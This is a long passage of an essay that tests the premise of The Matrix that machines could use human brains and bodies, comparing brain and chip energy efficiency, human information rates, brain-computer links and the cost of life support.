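A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values and a 16-bit number has 65,536, and multiplying short numbers takes much less energy. NVIDIA specifies 4 × 10^15 operations a second for a Rubin at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. At 1,800 watts, that is 2.2 trillion, 9.7 trillion and 19 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15 at 4 bits, but that figure relies on the chip skipping multiplications by zero. *Maia 200*, Microsoft's announcement of its own AI chip, gives over 10 × 10^15 at 4 bits within 750 watts, or at least 13 trillion per joule.

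Four bits is close to the precision of a synapse, for which Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. At 4 bits, a Rubin performs more than five times as many operations per joule as Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the brain and a little over half as many as the higher one, but it remains well below Sharma's whole range. Most of the 170 AI chips Olin-Ammentorp surveyed fell short of even 3.5 trillion operations per joule, so the comparison has moved in favour of chips.

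It may continue to do so. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the best AI chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* had found a doubling every three years for processors of this kind. Recent gains depend heavily on using numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's 2022 H100 at 1.4 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits. Doubling every two years would have brought this to nearly 6 trillion by 2026, but a Rubin performs 2.2 trillion.

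At 4 bits, progress has kept up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes Rubin's 35 × 10^15 operations per second as 3.5 times the speed of the previous generation, Blackwell. Blackwell therefore ran at about 10 × 10^15, and since it used about a kilowatt, it did roughly 10 trillion operations per joule. Rubin almost doubled that in two years. (Sharma's table lists 40 trillion for Blackwell, which doesn't fit these figures.) But chipmakers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because there is little left to remove below 4 bits.

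### Counting the body and the building

Every estimate of the brain's operations per joule falls to a fifth if we count the whole body's 100 watts. Chips also need other equipment, including ordinary processors, network switches and cooling. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2,500 watts for each, and that together they perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second at 4 bits. That is 14 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the 100 megawatts include cooling. If they don't, the figure falls to between 9 and 12 trillion, because Sharma gives 1.2 to 1.5 as the usual ratio of a data centre's total power to the power that reaches its computers.

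| Operations per joule, in trillions | Brain or chip alone | With body, or with data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, spikes at synapses (Olin-Ammentorp) | 3.5 to 35 | 0.7 to 7 |
| Brain, at 10^15 a second (Carlsmith) | 50 | 10 |
| Brain, wider counts (Sharma) | 50 to 5,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Rubin at 4 bits, top speed | 19 | 9 to 14 |
| Rubin at 16 bits, top speed | 2.2 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

When the whole body's energy use is counted, a data centre full of Rubin chips gets more operations from a joule than a person does on the simplest estimate of the brain's computing speed, and about as many on Carlsmith's. But on Sharma's central estimate of 10^16 operations a second, a person gets 100 trillion operations from a joule, seven to eleven times as many as the data centre.

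The chips' figures are also for top speeds, which chips rarely reach because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Sharma allows only 1 trillion operations per joule for AI hardware in real use, including cooling and idle time. By that figure, a living person matches a chip on the simplest estimate and beats it on the others. This is the strongest argument for the processor idea, and present evidence can't rule it out.

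The brain also has an advantage in memory. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so matching the lower figure would take about 200 of them, drawing about 370 kilowatts. However, a computer can keep data it doesn't need immediately on a cheap disk, and a person doesn't use most memories at any given moment.

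### Energy per finished task

Comparing finished work avoids the problem of defining an operation. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's energy by its output:

20 W × 60 s ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

A word takes 30 joules if the whole body is counted. Olin-Ammentorp compared the lower figure, for the brain alone, with published measurements of twelve language models on NVIDIA chips, assuming two tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) per word. The models used less energy per word than the brain did.

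Much of this advantage comes from batching, in which a chip answers many people at once. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model with 10 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 10 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one reading takes 3 milliseconds and, at 700 watts, about 2 joules. At two tokens a word, serving one user takes about 4 joules a word, or 42 joules with a model ten times as large. If fifty people use the larger model together, one reading serves all of them, and each person's share of the energy for reading falls below a joule a word, though the chip still uses energy on the arithmetic for each person. The brain is impressive at following a single train of thought because it doesn't need batching, but a machine intelligence with a great deal to think about could save energy by batching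 its own work.

Measurements from working data centres include more of the energy used. Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's AI assistant Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including idle machines and cooling. Dictating a 250-word page at speaking speed would take a person 75 seconds, during which the brain would use 1,500 joules and the whole body 7,500.

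Few people can compose that fast. Tomlinson, Black, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, assume that a writer produces 300 words an hour. At that rate, a page takes 50 minutes. The brain alone uses 60,000 joules in that time, and the whole body uses 300,000, about 350 times as much as the prompt. Tomlinson and colleagues compared carbon emissions instead of energy and found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page. That ratio is too high for the film's machines, because it includes a share of the emissions from everything a person does, such as driving and heating a house, which people in pods don't do.

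Answering a median prompt is not equivalent to writing a finished page, since many prompts ask for only a sentence or two. Harder tasks take far more computing. NVIDIA says that AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications. Fifteen times 864 joules is about 13,000 joules, still less than a quarter of what the writer's brain uses. Quality matters more, because a person who spends five minutes correcting the AI's page uses 30,000 joules of metabolic energy, more than the AI used to write it. Some tasks can't be compared because no machine can do them yet. Zador and colleagues give the example of separating an egg and making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

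The comparison should also include training, since the model would be useless without it. Training takes 50 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as 2,300 human bodies use in 25 years, but every copy of the model uses the same training. Spread over a trillion prompts, that energy adds 180 joules to each.

A common objection to all such comparisons is that the writer would have been alive anyway. A company that replaces a writer with software doesn't save the writer's 100 watts, so in a human society the AI's energy use is added to the writer's. This objection would not apply to machines that kept people only for their brains. They would have to count every joule of food and the fuel used to produce it, which is about 6 joules of oil for each joule of food, compared with 2.5 joules of fuel for each joule of electricity. Counting fuel on both sides increases the person's disadvantage by a further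 factor of more than two.

### How far chips can go

There is a physical minimum to the energy that ordinary computing needs. A bit has two possible states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possibilities become one. Physics does not allow the lost distinction to vanish altogether; it passes into the random motion of the surroundings, as heat. The smallest possible amount is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

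k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules,

where T is the temperature in kelvin, here that of the body, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. One joule could therefore erase about 3.4 × 10^20 bits.

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing data. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, describe a machine that copies data into blank memory by a reversible step. In principle, this copying can release arbitrarily little heat. But the memory is then full, and clearing it for reuse takes at least the Landauer limit in energy for every bit. Blank memory is therefore a resource, like a charged battery, and a calculation that omits the energy needed to prepare it can make a computer look infinitely efficient. A reversible computer would avoid most erasing by undoing its intermediate steps after saving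 the answer. Engineers have built small demonstrations, but none that competes with an ordinary chip.

At 4 bits, a Rubin uses 5 × 10^-14 joules per operation, 17 million times the limit for one bit. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a spike at a synapse uses about 10 million to 100 million times that limit. Neither could reach the limit, because a multiplication changes many bits and each change must be reliable.

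In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's chips. They considered the energy to switch the transistors, the energy to charge the wires between them, and the current that leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 (4,700 trillion) 4-bit operations per joule. The uncertainty is large because the limit depends on how small and reliable the parts can become.

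This limit is about 240 times what a Rubin achieves. Chips would reach it in 16 years if their efficiency doubled every two years, or in 24 if it doubled every three, although progress would probably slow down on the way. A chip at this limit would do 130 times as much per joule as Olin-Ammentorp's higher estimate for the brain. It would roughly match the top of Sharma's range for the brain alone, and do almost five times as much per joule as the same brain when the body's energy use is counted. So unless the highest estimates for the brain are too low, engineers could remove its advantage without inventing a new kind of computer.

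### Is the brain already at the limit?

The conclusion would be different if physics left little room for improvement on the brain. Yudkowsky (2021), a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that there was plenty of room. Nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) back across every stretch of membrane after each spike, and he estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. That ratio corresponds to a brain performing about 10^16 operations a second, each erasing one bit.

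In *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell replied that the brain comes close to the best that any conventional computer of its size and power could do, and that the Landauer limit for one bit is the wrong standard. Some steps in his argument are stronger than others.

He first argues that switches must be reliable. A switch that uses only the Landauer limit of energy is vulnerable to thermal noise, so a dependable one needs tens of times as much. This is correct, and engineers design transistors accordingly, but it accounts for a factor of less than a hundred out of the millions.

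Cannell next considers the energy needed to multiply as a synapse does, by letting a quantity of charge through. Charged particles arrive at random, so a count of N particles is uncertain by about the square root of N. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) therefore takes about 256 × 256, or 65,000, particles. He estimates around 10^-15 joules per operation, or between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. The reasoning is sound for that method and precision, but at the 26 levels of a real synapse, the same rule requires only about 680 particles and 10^-17 joules, thousands of times less than a spike at a synapse uses. A digital circuit can also multiply two 8-bit numbers in about 500 elementary switching steps. Even at 1.6 × 10^-19 joules each, over fifty times the Landauer limit, these steps would use 8 × 10^-17 joules, a twelfth of Cannell's figure, not counting the energy used by the wires.

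The argument depends mostly on the energy used by wires. Cannell attributes most of the brain's energy use to moving signals, and Sharma cites supporting research that puts communication at about 95 per cent of the energy used by nerve cells. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments, each about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) long, that must use roughly the Landauer limit to pass a bit to the next one. If that were a law, a brain-sized machine with as many long connections could not use much less energy than a brain.

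Much of the later argument on LessWrong was about whether Cannell's minimum is a law, and optical fibre shows that it isn't. Equipment that sends 100 billion bits a second through 80 kilometres of fibre uses about 5 watts, or 5 × 10^-11 joules per bit. Per nanometre, that is about 5,000 times less than Cannell's minimum. But the light's wavelength is more than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), which is too long for wiring as dense as the brain's.

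Cannell has a better case for short, thin connections. An axon in the cortex is about 0.4 micrometres thick. Given the usual electrical properties of membrane, each spike moves about 8,000 ions and uses about 1.3 × 10^-16 joules per micrometre of axon, not counting losses in the ion pumps. A wire on a chip uses almost as much, about 10^-16 joules, to carry a bit over the same distance. The axon's figure is about forty times Cannell's own minimum, but a well-timed spike can carry several bits, which brings the axon to within a factor of ten of that minimum.

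Known methods could still reduce this energy use. The energy to charge a wire falls with the square of the voltage, so a chip that could signal at a tenth of today's voltage would use a hundredth of the energy in its wires. Thicker insulation also helps, and many of the brain's long axons have it in the form of a fatty sheath. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the brain is far from the limits of physics, but the gap is much smaller, as Cannell argued, for a machine that must use ordinary charged wires and fit as many connections into as little space as the brain does. Cannell was also right that dividing by the Landauer limit exaggerates how much engineers could gain.

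Even if Cannell were right about everything, the machines would still not need people. His limit would apply to any device of the same size and wiring, so the best artificial device could come as close to that limit as a brain does, without needing the 80 watts that keep the rest of a body alive.

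## Getting usable work out of a brain

An advantage in operations per joule helps a machine intelligence only if it can use those operations on its own problems. This is easy with a chip, because the user can load a program and data into memory, run the program, copy out the result and start the next job. A brain's synapses are already busy, mostly with seeing, hearing, moving and keeping the body alive, and even its owner can direct only a little of this activity to a sum or a crossword. The machines would have to get a problem into the brain, make the brain work on it, get the answer out, and then repeat this for the next problem. Researchers have measured or attempted each of these steps.

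### Ten bits a second

A bit, in this context, is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how many bits a second people can take in and act on, and arrived at about ten. Their method is to count the different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, at about five characters a word. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average. The rate is therefore

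120 words × 5 characters × 1 bit ÷ 60 s = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people are slower anyway. The average typing speed was 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), or about 4 bits a second.

Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. A record holder learned the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft move their fingers very quickly but choose among fewer keys than a typist, and their rate is 10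 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also list some higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, so ten is a round figure that could be off by a factor of about four. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can deliver more than a billion bits a second, but almost none of that affects what the person does.

Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), but he thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, put a number on the body's movements. Fourteen groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, sampled ten times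 a second, come to

14 × log2(10) × 10 = 465 bits per second.

The estimate of 465 bits a second for walking treats every joint as free to take any position at any moment, whatever the others are doing. But a walking person's joints move together in a cycle that repeats every second or so, and anyone who has seen one step can predict most of the next. The same method would give the typist 47 bits a second instead of 10. The true figure for walking must be well below 465, though it may still be above 10. Someone who only has to tell a cat from a dog does still see the whole picture in colour and in detail, as Paradromics also points out, but an outside user receives only the answer.

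### Implants

Thought may run faster than the mouth and fingers can express it. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is meant to get around this bottleneck. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome that limit. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is less certain, because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. The speed of any hidden stream of thought is therefore still unknown.

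So far, people with implants have been slower than a good typist. Zheng and Meister cite an implant from 2021 that let its user write 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, or 1.5 bits a second. Another, from 2023, decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which would be about 5 bits a second if it made no mistakes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and in 2024 the company reported that its first user could control a cursor at 8 bits a second. The implant samples each electrode about 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits a sample, so it collects about 200 million bits of raw signal a second, or 25 million for every bit of cursor control.

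In 2025, engineers played sequences of tones to sheep and identified the tones from a 421-electrode implant in the auditory cortex, at more than 200 bits a second. Electrodes can evidently carry much more than 10 bits a second, but in this case the information came from a loudspeaker, and a microphone could have picked up the same tones.

Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side-channel probe, a device that picks up signs of what a system is doing without receiving its output. An implant in the language areas may detect words the person is about to say, but also words they are reading, imagining or deciding against. Jiang wants users to confirm what the implant sends, partly for ethical reasons that the film's machines would ignore. The machines would still have to distinguish the brain's answer from the guesses it had rejected, and extra electrodes would not make the brain reach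 an answer sooner.

Getting information into a brain is no easier than getting it out. Zheng and Meister describe decades of work on implants that sent camera signals to surviving cells in blind people's eyes, after which every patient remained legally blind. In a trial published in 2025, a newer implant under the retina gave 26 of 32 patients a useful improvement in reading an eye chart, but it has only 378 pixels, while a healthy eye has six million cones. Even with a healthy brain, the quickest way to put in a complicated problem is still to show it a page of text. At 45 bits a second, a one-megabyte file would take two days of nonstop reading.

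An H100 chip would read the same file from its memory in 0.3 microseconds. That traffic stays inside the machine, so the chip's exchange with neighbouring chips may be a fairer comparison. It runs at up to 900 gigabytes a second, or 720 billion times a person's 10 bits a second. All 8.2 billion people together could put out 82 billion bits a second, which a single optical fibre can carry.

The slow input also makes the brain's memory, at least 59 terabytes by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, less useful than it looked in the comparison with chips. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which is under a ten-thousandth of that capacity. They assume that unconscious learning adds little, which they argue for but cannot prove.

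### Human computers

If a user could set the brain's internal operations to work on a chosen problem, ten bits a second of input and output would be enough for problems that are short to state and answer but hard to solve. A supercomputer may also run for a month on such a problem and output only "yes" or "no".

Employers have used human brains for calculation on a large scale. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony used a factory-style division of labour to calculate new mathematical tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and several dozen workers filled in the numbers using only addition and subtraction. In later offices, human computers used desk calculators to work out star positions, the paths of shells and the results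 of wind-tunnel tests.

Suppose one of these people multiplies two five-digit numbers with pencil and paper. The two numbers contain 33 bits in total, and the product contains about as many, so at 10 bits a second, reading the problem and writing down the answer should take about 7 seconds. A practised person takes about a minute to do the whole job. In that minute, the body uses 6,000 joules, and about 4 × 10^15 spikes reach the brain's synapses, on the simplest estimate of the brain's speed. At top speed, an H100 does about 30 trillion multiplications a second on numbers three times as long, so it can do more than 250 trillion on 6,000 joules.

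In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found that machines had cut the cost of a calculation done by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Chips have become much better since then.

Human computers had no clear advantage in energy even over ENIAC, the room-sized electronic computer that the US Army commissioned during the Second World War. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one shell, and at 100 watts the body used 7.2 million joules in that time. ENIAC took 30 seconds and, at about 150 kilowatts, used 4.5 million joules.

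### Why a brain cannot run another program

Human computers were slow partly because nerve cells are slow. A spike lasts about a millisecond and takes a few more to affect the next cell, so a signal can pass through perhaps a hundred cells in half a second. A transistor switches in well under a nanosecond, and a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes a billion cycles in the same half-second. The brain makes up for its slow cells by doing an enormous number of things at once, which helps with seeing but not with long multiplication, where each step has to wait for the one before.

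People can't follow many chains of reasoning at once either. Zheng and Meister point out that a chess player who could examine several lines of play in parallel would have a great advantage, yet even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Nobody knows why, but they mention a theory that the brain evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place and move in one direction at a time, and that thinking uses the same machinery.

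A slow processor would still be of some use if the machines could reprogram it. A computer stores its program as data, which a user can replace instantly, but a brain's synapses both store and compute, so there is no separate program to replace. Learning a new skill requires changing a great many synapses, and practice is the only known way to make the right changes. Jiang thinks brain stimulation might speed up practice but doubts it could take the place of practice. A pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex suits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, and would not fit anyone else's.

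Copying a trained brain is also out of reach. A company that has trained one AI model can load it onto thousands of chips, but each person has to be taught separately. To copy what one person has learned, the machines would have to measure some 100 trillion synapses and then set as many in another brain. Even an instrument that handled a million synapses a second, which doesn't exist, would need about three years to measure them and another three to set them. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, but they had to cut a dead brain into thousands of slices to do it.

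No one can reset a brain. An engineer who doubts a chip's answer can restore the memory to its earlier state and run the program again, changing one thing at a time to find the fault. A person who repeats a calculation remembers the first attempt and may be more tired or bored. Offices of human computers therefore often gave the same work to two people and compared the results, which doubled the cost.

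### Brains as parts of a machine

A few laboratories have connected brains directly to computers and used the brains as components. The most practical use was image triage, in which a person watches pictures flash past while a computer checks an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp, for signs of interest. Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010), in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, showed people 5 to 10 images a second. At that speed a viewer can still get the gist of a picture, but the time taken to press a button varies so much that the computer may match the press to the wrong picture.

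The computer takes one second of signals after each image, about 6,400 numbers from 64 electrodes. For each tenth of a second, it combines the electrodes' readings into one number, giving the most weight to the electrodes that best separated target images from others in a training session. It then combines the ten numbers into one score. A high score means that something caught the viewer's attention, but it doesn't identify what it was.

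*Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search* (Gerson, Parra and Sajda, 2006) describes an earlier version of the system, which used such scores to reorder sequences of 2,500 images. Across five viewers, an average of 92 per cent of the targets ended up among the first 250 images.

In the 2010 test, five people searched a large satellite image for missile sites. Vision software first picked out the 40 most likely locations. Sajda and colleagues mixed pictures of these with 760 others, because viewers lose concentration when targets are too common or too rare, and showed all 800 at 5 a second. Using the EEG scores roughly halved false alarms. With the resulting list, people found targets about four times as fast as when they searched the image unaided, although some of that gain came from the software. Each viewer's brain contributed only a quarter of a bit per second at most,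 since it judged 40 relevant pictures in 160 seconds and each judgment supplied no more than one bit.

In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) made a network out of rats. They implanted electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch, so that a computer could stimulate the brain and record from it. In one task, four rats received one of two patterns of stimulation, and the computer used the activity of about 50 nerve cells to identify the pattern. It was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for single rats and 54 per cent when there was no stimulation. At 74 per cent accuracy, each answer carries about 0.18 bits of information. With trials of about 25 seconds, the network delivered 0.007 bits a second.

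Pais-Vieira and colleagues also used three rats as a memory. The computer decoded the pattern from the first rat, passed it to the second, then to the third, and then back to the first. All four steps succeeded 35 per cent of the time, so each step worked about 77 per cent of the time. The 35 per cent rate is well above the 6 per cent expected by chance, but it is poor for storing one bit.

The same laboratory also used three rats to forecast rain, but the computer did the only reasoning in the task, which was to combine two facts with an "and". One rat received a pattern for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received a pattern for rising or falling air pressure. If the decoded signals meant that the temperature was rising and the pressure falling, the computer sent all three rats the pattern for a higher chance of rain. Otherwise it sent the pattern for a lower chance. It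 then decoded their responses as the forecast. The rats passed the signals along and introduced errors, and the forecasts were right 41 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent without stimulation.

The rats also had to be motivated and attentive. Pais-Vieira and colleagues kept them short of water and rewarded success with a drink. In a task that required the rats to synchronise their brain activity, they succeeded in 58 per cent of trials, compared with 31 per cent without the reward and 39 per cent under anaesthetic. The decoding also failed when the rats groomed themselves instead of paying attention. Although the rats would still need to pay attention, more electrodes would probably improve the results, since accuracy was still rising with the number of cells recorded.

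People can at least understand the task. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) linked people in groups of three, without surgery, to play a game like Tetris. Two Senders could see whether a falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and the flashing showed up in the EEG. A magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head then made the Receiver see a flash of light for "yes" or nothing for "no". The Receiver, who could not see the gap the block had to fill, decided whether to turn it and answered the same way, by looking at a light.

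Five groups made the right move in 81 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The software falsified one Sender's advice in 10 of the 16 trials, but the Receivers learned to trust the other Sender. The system took about 10 seconds to read a decision and left 8 seconds between pulses for safety, so each round lasted nearly half a minute. In that time, about a third of a bit passed from the reliable Sender to the Receiver. Implanted electrodes would be faster, but so would giving the instruction aloud.

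### Using brains only for what they do well

It makes little sense to use a brain to multiply or relay bits. Pais-Vieira and colleagues expect networks of brains to be better suited to the problems that animals face in nature than to the usual problems of digital computers. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), two or three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm, which is much closer to a brain's normal work. A machine intelligence might likewise use people only to recognise images or to judge plans that a computer had drawn up. The low data rate would then hardly matter, because one well-chosen "yes" or "no" could be very useful. The proposal makes sense as long as brains recognise and judge better than software does.

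Computer vision was poor when image triage began. MIT Technology Review's *Subliminal Search* (2006) described it as too primitive to tell a prowler from a postman, and four years later Sajda and colleagues thought that general-purpose vision was many years, if not decades, away. But in 2015 a Microsoft program made errors on 4.9 per cent of the pictures in a test with a thousand kinds of object, while a trained person had made errors on about 5.1 per cent. The test favoured the software a little, because many of the categories were breeds of dog. The AI systems of 2026 can describe and answer questions about photographs of almost any everyday subject, although they still make mistakes that a person would not.

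Software also uses less energy than a person to recognise images. A person who views 10 images a second uses 10 joules per image, counting the whole body. A standard image-recognition network needs about 8 billion operations per image. An H100 running at a fifth of its top speed could process 24,000 images a second this way, using 0.03 joules on each. A network that needed a hundred times as much arithmetic would use only 3 joules per image.

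Human judgment can stop improving a machine's plans once the machine is good enough, as happened in chess. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a chess program could do better than the program alone. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Most plans lack the fixed rules and clear result of chess, so experienced people may still be better judges of open-ended questions, such as which line of research deserves ten years of work. This is hard to measure, and the lead may not last.

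People will always be the authority on what interests them. Sajda and colleagues built a second system on this basis. The viewer browsed a sample of pictures without naming a target, and the software used the EEG scores to guess which pictures had appealed and find more like them. This information is useful to a search engine but has hardly any value for a machine whose goals don't depend on what people like.

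Humans most clearly outperform machines at physical work in unfamiliar places, such as Zador's example of making an omelette in a strange kitchen. Robots are still clumsy at such jobs, and a person needs little practice to learn a new one. But Jiang argues that these skills depend on more than the brain. A cyclist stays upright because the brain, muscles, senses and bicycle continually correct one another, and a brain cut off from the rest would have nothing to correct. The film's machines keep people motionless in pods, where this ability is useless. To use it, they would have to release people who were willing to do the work.

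## Life support: the upkeep of a body and of neurons in a dish

People lying motionless in pods can't look after themselves, so the machines would have to provide all their life support, from food and oxygen to waste removal and protection from infection. Space agencies and hospitals already do this for people, and their figures give a fair idea of the resources needed.

### A day's supplies

NASA keeps detailed accounts of what a crew consumes, because a spacecraft has to carry or recycle all of it. The agency's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* gives engineers a common set of design figures, which makes their studies easier to compare. Lunarpedia's *Needs and Effluents*, a wiki page that credits NASA for its figures, lists what enters and leaves one person's body in a day at a metabolic rate of 137 watts. The last column below scales those amounts down to the 97 watts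 of the person in the pod. The scaling is rough for water, because the kidneys need some however little a person eats.

| Kilograms per person per day | At 137 watts | At 97 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Food in, dry weight | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Water in, including water in food | 3.53 | 2.5 |
| Carbon dioxide out | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Water out, in breath and sweat | 2.28 | 1.6 |
| Urine out | 1.50 | 1.1 |

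The person in the pod takes in about 3.5 kilograms a day, or about 100 tonnes in 80 years, and nearly all of it comes out as waste. The person also needs suitable air. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) requires a cabin temperature between 18 and 27 °C and oxygen at close to its normal pressure. It also allows each astronaut 3,035 kcal a day, about 50% more than the pod ration, because astronauts work and exercise.

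On Earth, the oxygen costs almost nothing. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10^18 kilograms of it, enough for 8.2 billion people to breathe for more than 600,000 years even if no plant replaced any, and a fan using a watt or two can deliver one person's share. In a sealed habitat, the usual method is to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. This takes at least 474,000 joules for every 32 grams of oxygen, so the person in the pod needs

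(600 g ÷ 32 g) × 474,000 J ÷ 86,400 s = 103 watts,

which is more than the person's whole metabolic rate. Real equipment needs about half as much again. Crops could supply the oxygen instead, since the plants that feed one person release about as much as that person breathes, but under the film's dark sky they would need nearly 4 kilowatts of electricity for their lamps.

In a 2018 study of the environmental footprint of treating septic shock, Forbes McGain and colleagues found that an intensive-care unit used about 140 kilowatt-hours a day for each patient in Australia and 270 in the United States. That is 6 and 11 kilowatts of continuous power, most of it for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. People in pods would mostly be healthier than these patients and would need less. But even a perfect engine would get only 5.3 watts from a person's body heat, which is less than a single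 6-watt pump would use.

### Years without moving

Muscle and bone waste away when they have no load to bear. In studies that Adrian LeBlanc and colleagues published in 1990 and 1992, healthy men stayed in bed for 17 weeks. Their calf muscles shrank by about 30 per cent, and their heel bones lost about 10 per cent of their mineral. Fitness declines even faster. In 1966, physiologists in Dallas kept five young men in bed for three weeks, and their maximum oxygen uptake during exercise fell by about a quarter. Researchers retested the men thirty years later and found that ageing had reduced their capacity for physical work less than the three weeks in bed had.

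The film accurately shows Neo's muscles wasted when he leaves his pod, and his rescuers have to rebuild them. This might not matter to a machine that used bodies only for heat or thought, although a body with ten kilograms less muscle gives off about 6 watts less heat at rest. Immobility also has more dangerous effects. Calcium lost from the bones can form kidney stones, and blood is more likely to clot in legs that never move.

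Skin breaks down when the body's weight presses on the same places for hours. In 2018, Sonia Labeau and colleagues surveyed 13,254 intensive-care patients in 90 countries on a single day and found that about 27 per cent had pressure injuries. Nurses try to prevent them by turning patients every few hours. The liquid in the film's pods would help, because it supports the whole body evenly, but skin can't soak indefinitely. Researchers who float volunteers in a bath for days to simulate weightlessness put a waterproof sheet between the skin and the water.

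Morpheus says the machines feed people intravenously, which is the riskiest way to do it. The tube leads into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. In a 2013 review of people who live at home on intravenous food, Dreesen and colleagues found between 0.38 and 4.58 bloodstream infections per 1,000 days, with a median of 1.31. At the median rate, a person in a pod would have

1.31 ÷ 1,000 × 80 × 365 = 38 infections

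in 80 years, any of which could be fatal without prompt treatment. Long-term intravenous feeding can also damage the liver. In a French group of 90 patients, Cavicchi and colleagues (2000) estimated that half would develop serious liver complications within six years, though the patients' bowel disease probably contributed and doctors have since improved the fat mixtures they use.

A tube into the stomach avoids most of these problems, and hospitals prefer it for anyone whose gut works. With enough care, people can live this way for decades. Edwarda O'Bara, an American who fell into a diabetic coma at 16, survived for 42 years. Her mother, and later her sister, fed her through a tube and turned her every two hours, day and night.

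Joseph Dasta and colleagues (2005) found that intensive care in American hospitals cost about $3,200 a day, in 2002 dollars, from the third day onwards for a patient not on a ventilator. A perfect engine could turn a day of the patient's body heat into about one cent's worth of electricity. Most of the hospital's bill pays for staff and buildings, so machines with capable robots might provide the care far more cheaply. But a robot that can turn, wash and treat a person can also build or repair things, so using it for care means giving up some of that other work.

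### Growing an adult

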